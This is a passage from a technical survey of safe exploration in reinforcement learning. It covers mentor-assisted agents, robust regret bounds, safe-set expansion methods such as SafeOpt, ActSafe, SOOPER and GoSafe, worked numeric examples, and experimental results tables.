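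The pessimistic agent tries to keep the total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's, which is much harder than keeping the average risk per round low. Even a risk of 0.001 per round makes catastrophe practically certain over a million rounds.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They represent the possible situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divide this range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small risk. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help the agent predict which is safe in the next.

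Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 times in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, where the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues combine a standard algorithm for predicting the mentor's action with a familiarity test. The agent takes the predicted action if it has seen the mentor take that action in a nearby situation, and asks otherwise. The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the test limits how much risk each one adds. As the number of rounds grows, the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both go to zero.

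In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They divide the agent's shortfall in reward relative to the mentor into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. An agent that avoids catastrophe by keeping its total extra risk low also limits both losses, so it obtains nearly as much reward as the mentor.

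Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap counts as a success, because the mentor could do no better from there. They need the separate safety theorem to rule this out. Plaut and colleagues compare two complete runs from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap in the first step keeps doing worse than a mentor who avoids it.

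In the table, T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Work | Environments | Assumption about the mentor | Performance | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | any on a countable list | policy is on a countable list | at least the mentor's, eventually | chance per step goes to zero |
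| Kosoy | finite number, with finitely many states | avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | average regret against the best policy of (1 − γ)^(1/4) | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinitely many states, with local generalisation | policy is in a known, learnable class | average regret against the mentor of T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The result in the last row gets much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the share of steps in which the agent asks takes a run 16 times as long with one dimension and about four million times as long with ten. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so it has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help a great deal.

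The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet has for complex inputs. Because the agent never uses rewards, the result gives no reason to expect it to do better than a mediocre mentor.

### Learning which worst case applies

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs an exactly true model on its list. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy weaken this requirement in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, where a model gives each action a set of probability distributions. In every round, nature may pick any distribution from the set, even in response to the agent's past actions. A household robot's model, for example, could give exact probabilities for the robot's own movements but only a broad set of distributions for what people will do. A model is true if nature always picks from its sets, so several models can be true at once.

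A model's guarantee is the highest worst-case reward of any action under that model. Appel and Kosoy define regret as the agent's shortfall from the true model's guarantee. If several models are true, an agent with low regret earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest of their guarantees.

Measuring regret this way gives a worst-case agent a reason to explore. Suppose a known slot machine pays 0.5 in every round. A new machine pays at least 0.7 in every round under model A, and between 0 and 0.3 under model B. The agent can therefore guarantee itself 0.7 a round if A is true and 0.5 if B is true. If it never tries the new machine and A is true, its regret is 0.2 a round, or 2 over ten rounds. If it tries the new machine once and then keeps the better one, its regret is at most 0.5, which occurs if B is true and the pull pays nothing. It should therefore try the new machine,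 whereas a maxmin agent that took the worst case over both models would never do so.

The agent is still pessimistic about whatever a model leaves unspecified, since nature may always choose the worst distribution the model allows. But it assumes it can learn which model is true. Lu and colleagues' algorithm for robust planning similarly separates what the learner can find out from what it cannot.

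Whether such learning succeeds depends on the models. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that balance the reward it may lose against the information it will gain. Learning is difficult when a model predicts almost the same results as the agent's current estimate but guarantees much more reward, because the agent could miss that reward for a long time without noticing. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty with the decision-estimation coefficient, which determines whether any algorithm can keep total regret below the number of rounds raised to some power less than 1, so that average regret goes to zero.

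For tasks with finitely many states, divided into episodes, their bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the number of episodes increases a hundredfold, the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth of its previous value, compared with about a fifth for the best earlier bound. For slot-machine problems with a linear structure, they improve on a bound from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), which introduced this way of learning about machines with unknown sets of distributions.

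Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares robust bandits with an easier problem, in which an adversary may choose any distribution that is not too concentrated. Plaut and colleagues assume this for some of their results. The easier problem has efficient algorithms, given a routine that finds the best hypothesis for any data, but its learner knows the adversary's set of distributions from the start. In a robust bandit problem, the learner must also learn that set.

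These guarantees also depend on there being no traps. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model's guarantee for an action is the same in every round, whatever the agent did earlier, so a bad choice does harm for at most one round or episode. If a bad choice could do permanent harm, the agent would again face Kosoy's two actions and be unable to tell which is the trap.

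## Exploring only where safety is established

Kosoy's agent in the last section tested ordinary payoffs freely and was cautious only about traps, but it needed an advisor to show it which actions were safe. An agent that can measure safety for itself may not need one. Designers of such agents keep harm and reward on separate scales. The agent assumes the worst level of safety consistent with its data and stays in the region where even that level is acceptable. Within this region, it chooses whatever looks most informative or most rewarding.

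Suppose a machine moves along a line, and a measure of its safety, such as wheel grip, must not fall below 0. The measure is 1 at position 0 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At position x it is therefore at least 1 − 2x, so every position up to 0.5 is provably safe. The machine goes to 0.4, where the measure could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8, and finds that it is 0.9. By the same reasoning, the region known to be safe now extends to 0.4 + 0.9/2 = 0.85.

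The measurement could not have shrunk the region, because even the lowest possible reading, 0.2, would have left the boundary at 0.5. The machine can now measure again further out. If safety really falls to 0 at position 1.2, repeated measurements move the boundary closer and closer to 1.2 but never past it. Researchers call this process safe-set expansion.

### Being able to return

A place that does an agent no harm can still trap it. A rover at the bottom of a crater, for example, may be undamaged but unable to climb out. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore define safety by the ability to return. If someone recalls the agent at a random time, it must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability. This probability is averaged over random outcomes and the agent's beliefs about the environment.

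They require one return plan that works well enough across all the models. Suppose the way home is equally likely to be the upper or the lower path, and a wrong turn would strand the agent. A way home exists in both cases, but the agent has only an even chance of taking it. Planning with the average model would not be safe either. Suppose a gate is either always open or always locked. In the average model, it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing seems certain to get through.

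Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. This guarantees the required safety but rules out some safe plans.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using height data for an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

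| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Among the cautious rovers, a looser requirement allowed more learning. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average model did as badly as the unrestricted one. These results come from a single map, so the level that allows the most learning could easily be different on another map.

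### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) avoid the problem of return by studying decisions that an agent can change at will, such as the settings of a medical stimulator. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting with the highest reward but must never try one whose reward is below a safety threshold h.

SafeOpt models this quantity with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which gives a lower limit ℓ(x) and an upper limit u(x) for each setting x. If L is the fastest rate at which the reward can change, SafeOpt accepts a new setting x′ as safe when some setting x that it has already accepted satisfies

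ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

It then finds the safe settings that might be the best one, or that might enlarge the safe set if the result came out at the upper limit. Of these, it tries the one with the widest gap between its limits. In the machine example, it would first measure at 0.5, where safety could be anything from 0 to 2 and a reading of 2 would move the boundary to 1.5.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. They compared it with Safe-UCB, which tries the safe setting with the highest upper limit on reward. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable setting on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because the rewards at the edge of its safe set were barely above the threshold, so its rule did not select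 those settings.

### What information is worth to such an agent

Safe-UCB's failure suggests that optimism about reward does not by itself make an agent value information about safety. The value of that information also depends on what the agent expects to find beyond the boundary.

Suppose the machine has ten rounds and gets a reward of 0.5 per round at any position up to 0.5. Position 0.7, like the new slot machine, gives either 0.9 or 0.1 in every round, and one visit reveals which. The machine cannot go there until it can prove that 0.7 is safe, and a reading of at least 0.6 at position 0.4 would prove it. The table shows how much that proof would raise the scores of four agents that differ only in how they treat reward. Without it, each scores 5.

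| Treatment of reward | Score with proof that 0.7 is safe | Gain from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| Expected utility, even odds of 0.9 | 6.80 | 1.80 |
| Maxmin, probability of 0.9 from 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.48 | 0.48 |
| Maxmin, probability of 0.9 from 0.08 to 0.92 | 5.00 | 0 |

The last agent would not visit 0.7 even if it knew the position was safe, so it has no reason to take the reading at 0.4, although it would lose nothing by doing so. An agent that is also pessimistic about the reading would see no value in it even if it knew that 0.7 had a payoff of 0.9, because in the worst case the reading is 0.2 and the boundary stays where it is. SafeOpt avoids this by using the lower limit to decide where it may go and the upper limit to decide what is worth measuring.

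The optimistic agent overestimates the value of the proof, since at even odds the average gain is 1.8, not 4. It may therefore give up more reward to take measurements than it gains from them. This mistake can reduce its reward but not its safety, because its safety rule does not depend on its optimism. For the same reason, it would not go to 0.7 without proof of safety, however large the possible payoff there.

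### Learning a model of the environment

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined SafeOpt's expanding region with the requirement that the agent be able to return, and tested this on a rover exploring an unknown map. The method works when the number of states is finite and each move has a predictable result, so a robot that has to learn how its own movements work needs a more general method.

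ActSafe (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) learns a model of how the environment responds and keeps every version of the model that fits the data. It allows a policy only if the expected total cost stays within a budget even under the version that predicts the highest cost. At first it ignores reward and chooses the allowed policy that visits the situations where the model is least certain. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward under the same cost limit. The practical version estimates reward using the most favourable model.

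As and colleagues prove that ActSafe stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability, and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The number of episodes that the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

In tests on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on its average model did incur them, and so did an exploration method with no safety limit. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward on the pendulum task.

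As and colleagues also tested a version that uses neural networks to control simulated robots from camera images. It broke the safety limits much less than the other methods did, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. However, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Those steps were less than 5 per cent of all its data, but anyone using a real robot would need a safe way to collect them.

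### Experiments from 2026

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises ActSafe's first phase because the agent can perform arbitrarily badly while it ignores reward. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together. It starts with a safe, cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator or stored data, and switches to that policy whenever further exploration might exceed the budget.

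Suppose the safety budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6. It expects its next action, followed by the cautious policy, to use another 2, and adds 1.5 because it is unsure of its model. The total is 9.5, so it goes ahead. If it were less sure and added 3, the total would be 11 and the cautious policy would take over. When SOOPER plans, though, it also adds a bonus to the reward for the same uncertainty. The agent therefore seeks out situations its model is uncertain about, as optimistic actor-critic does without any safety limit, but only as far as the budget allows.

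Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also kept to the limit in five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one in which the cautious policy had trained. In each task, it matched or beat every other method that kept to the limit.

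Like ActSafe, SOOPER limits the expected total cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work. The neural-network versions of both algorithms measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. The networks can all make the same mistake, and the proofs do not cover that case.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead requires every state to be safe. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, suits a rover with little computing power. The algorithm is given the results of the rover's moves, but it has to estimate the safety and reward of each place by averaging nearby measurements. The rover enters a new place only if it can also get back, and it starts seeking reward once the safe region is known well enough.

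The method was tested on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, where rewards were random and slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The other method in the table uses Gaussian processes.

| Result | CoLSafe-MDP | Gaussian-process method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Time spent computing during exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

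Murali and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a larger safe region. They report 1,979 safe places compared with 674, but a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600, so at least the first count must be wrong. The Gaussian-process method also stops expanding once its best plan leads back into the region it already knows, which may explain part of its lower reward. On a synthetic 20 × 20 grid, the two methods earned similar rewards and neither broke the safety limit.

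### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantees all require a safe starting place or policy and a correct assumption about how fast safety can change or which models are possible. The agent also needs a safety signal it can measure before harm occurs. A sensor that reports only whether the machine has crashed gives the same reading at 0.4 whether safety there is 0.2 or 1.8, so the boundary would stay at 0.5.

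In the example, the machine assumed that safety changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the true limit were 4, safety at position 0.4 could have been −0.6, so the machine's first move could have caused harm. Assuming too high a limit is safe but can prevent exploration. If the machine had assumed 20, it could have proved safety only as far as 0.05, and with steps of 0.1 it would never have left its starting point.

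Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how often such mistakes cause harm. SafeOpt's guarantee requires an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of how complicated the function is. For each of three ways of setting SafeOpt's limits, they ran it 10,000 times on one test function.

| How SafeOpt set its limits | Runs with an unsafe choice |
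|---|---|
| A common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| A proven formula with the true norm | 0 |
| The same formula with too low a norm | 1,338 |

The formula should have kept unsafe runs to about 1 per cent, but with the wrong norm 13 per cent were unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound on the norm from what engineers usually know. Every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had used a rule of thumb.

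Their alternative, LoSBO, decides what is safe using only a limit on the rate of change and a limit on measurement error. The Gaussian process only suggests which safe setting to try next, so a mistake in it can waste measurements but can't cause harm. If both limits are correct, LoSBO is guaranteed to stay safe. It isn't guaranteed to explore well, although it did in their experiments.

Finding a valid limit on the rate of change is not trivial either, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes. For the Mars terrain, for example, Murali and colleagues reused the value from their synthetic grid instead of deriving one from the terrain itself. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that an algorithm can estimate the norm from data and still be safe with high probability. But Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating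 the rate of change this way, because the agent has to collect the data by trying settings that must already be safe.

### A better region out of reach

Even with correct assumptions, the agent may miss the best position. Suppose safety falls below 0 between positions 1.2 and 1.4, and the highest rewards lie beyond 1.4. Measurements below 1.2 cannot prove that a position beyond 1.4 is safe, because the same proof would also show that the unsafe positions in between are safe. SafeOpt still meets its guarantee, which is only to find the best position that the agent can safely reach.

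Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way for some machines to reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. If the positions are settings of a robot's controller, a bad setting usually takes a moment to cause harm. GoSafe first explores as SafeOpt does, then learns which states the robot can still recover from by switching to a known safe setting. After that, it tries settings that haven't been proven safe and switches back to a safe one when the robot nears the edge of those states. They tested this on a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm and proved that, under suitable conditions, GoSafe finds the best safe setting anywhere with high probability.

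This works only if the agent can intervene in time. A rover facing a crevasse cannot try the far side and then turn back, so it would need information from elsewhere, such as a satellite image or a mentor who knows another way round.
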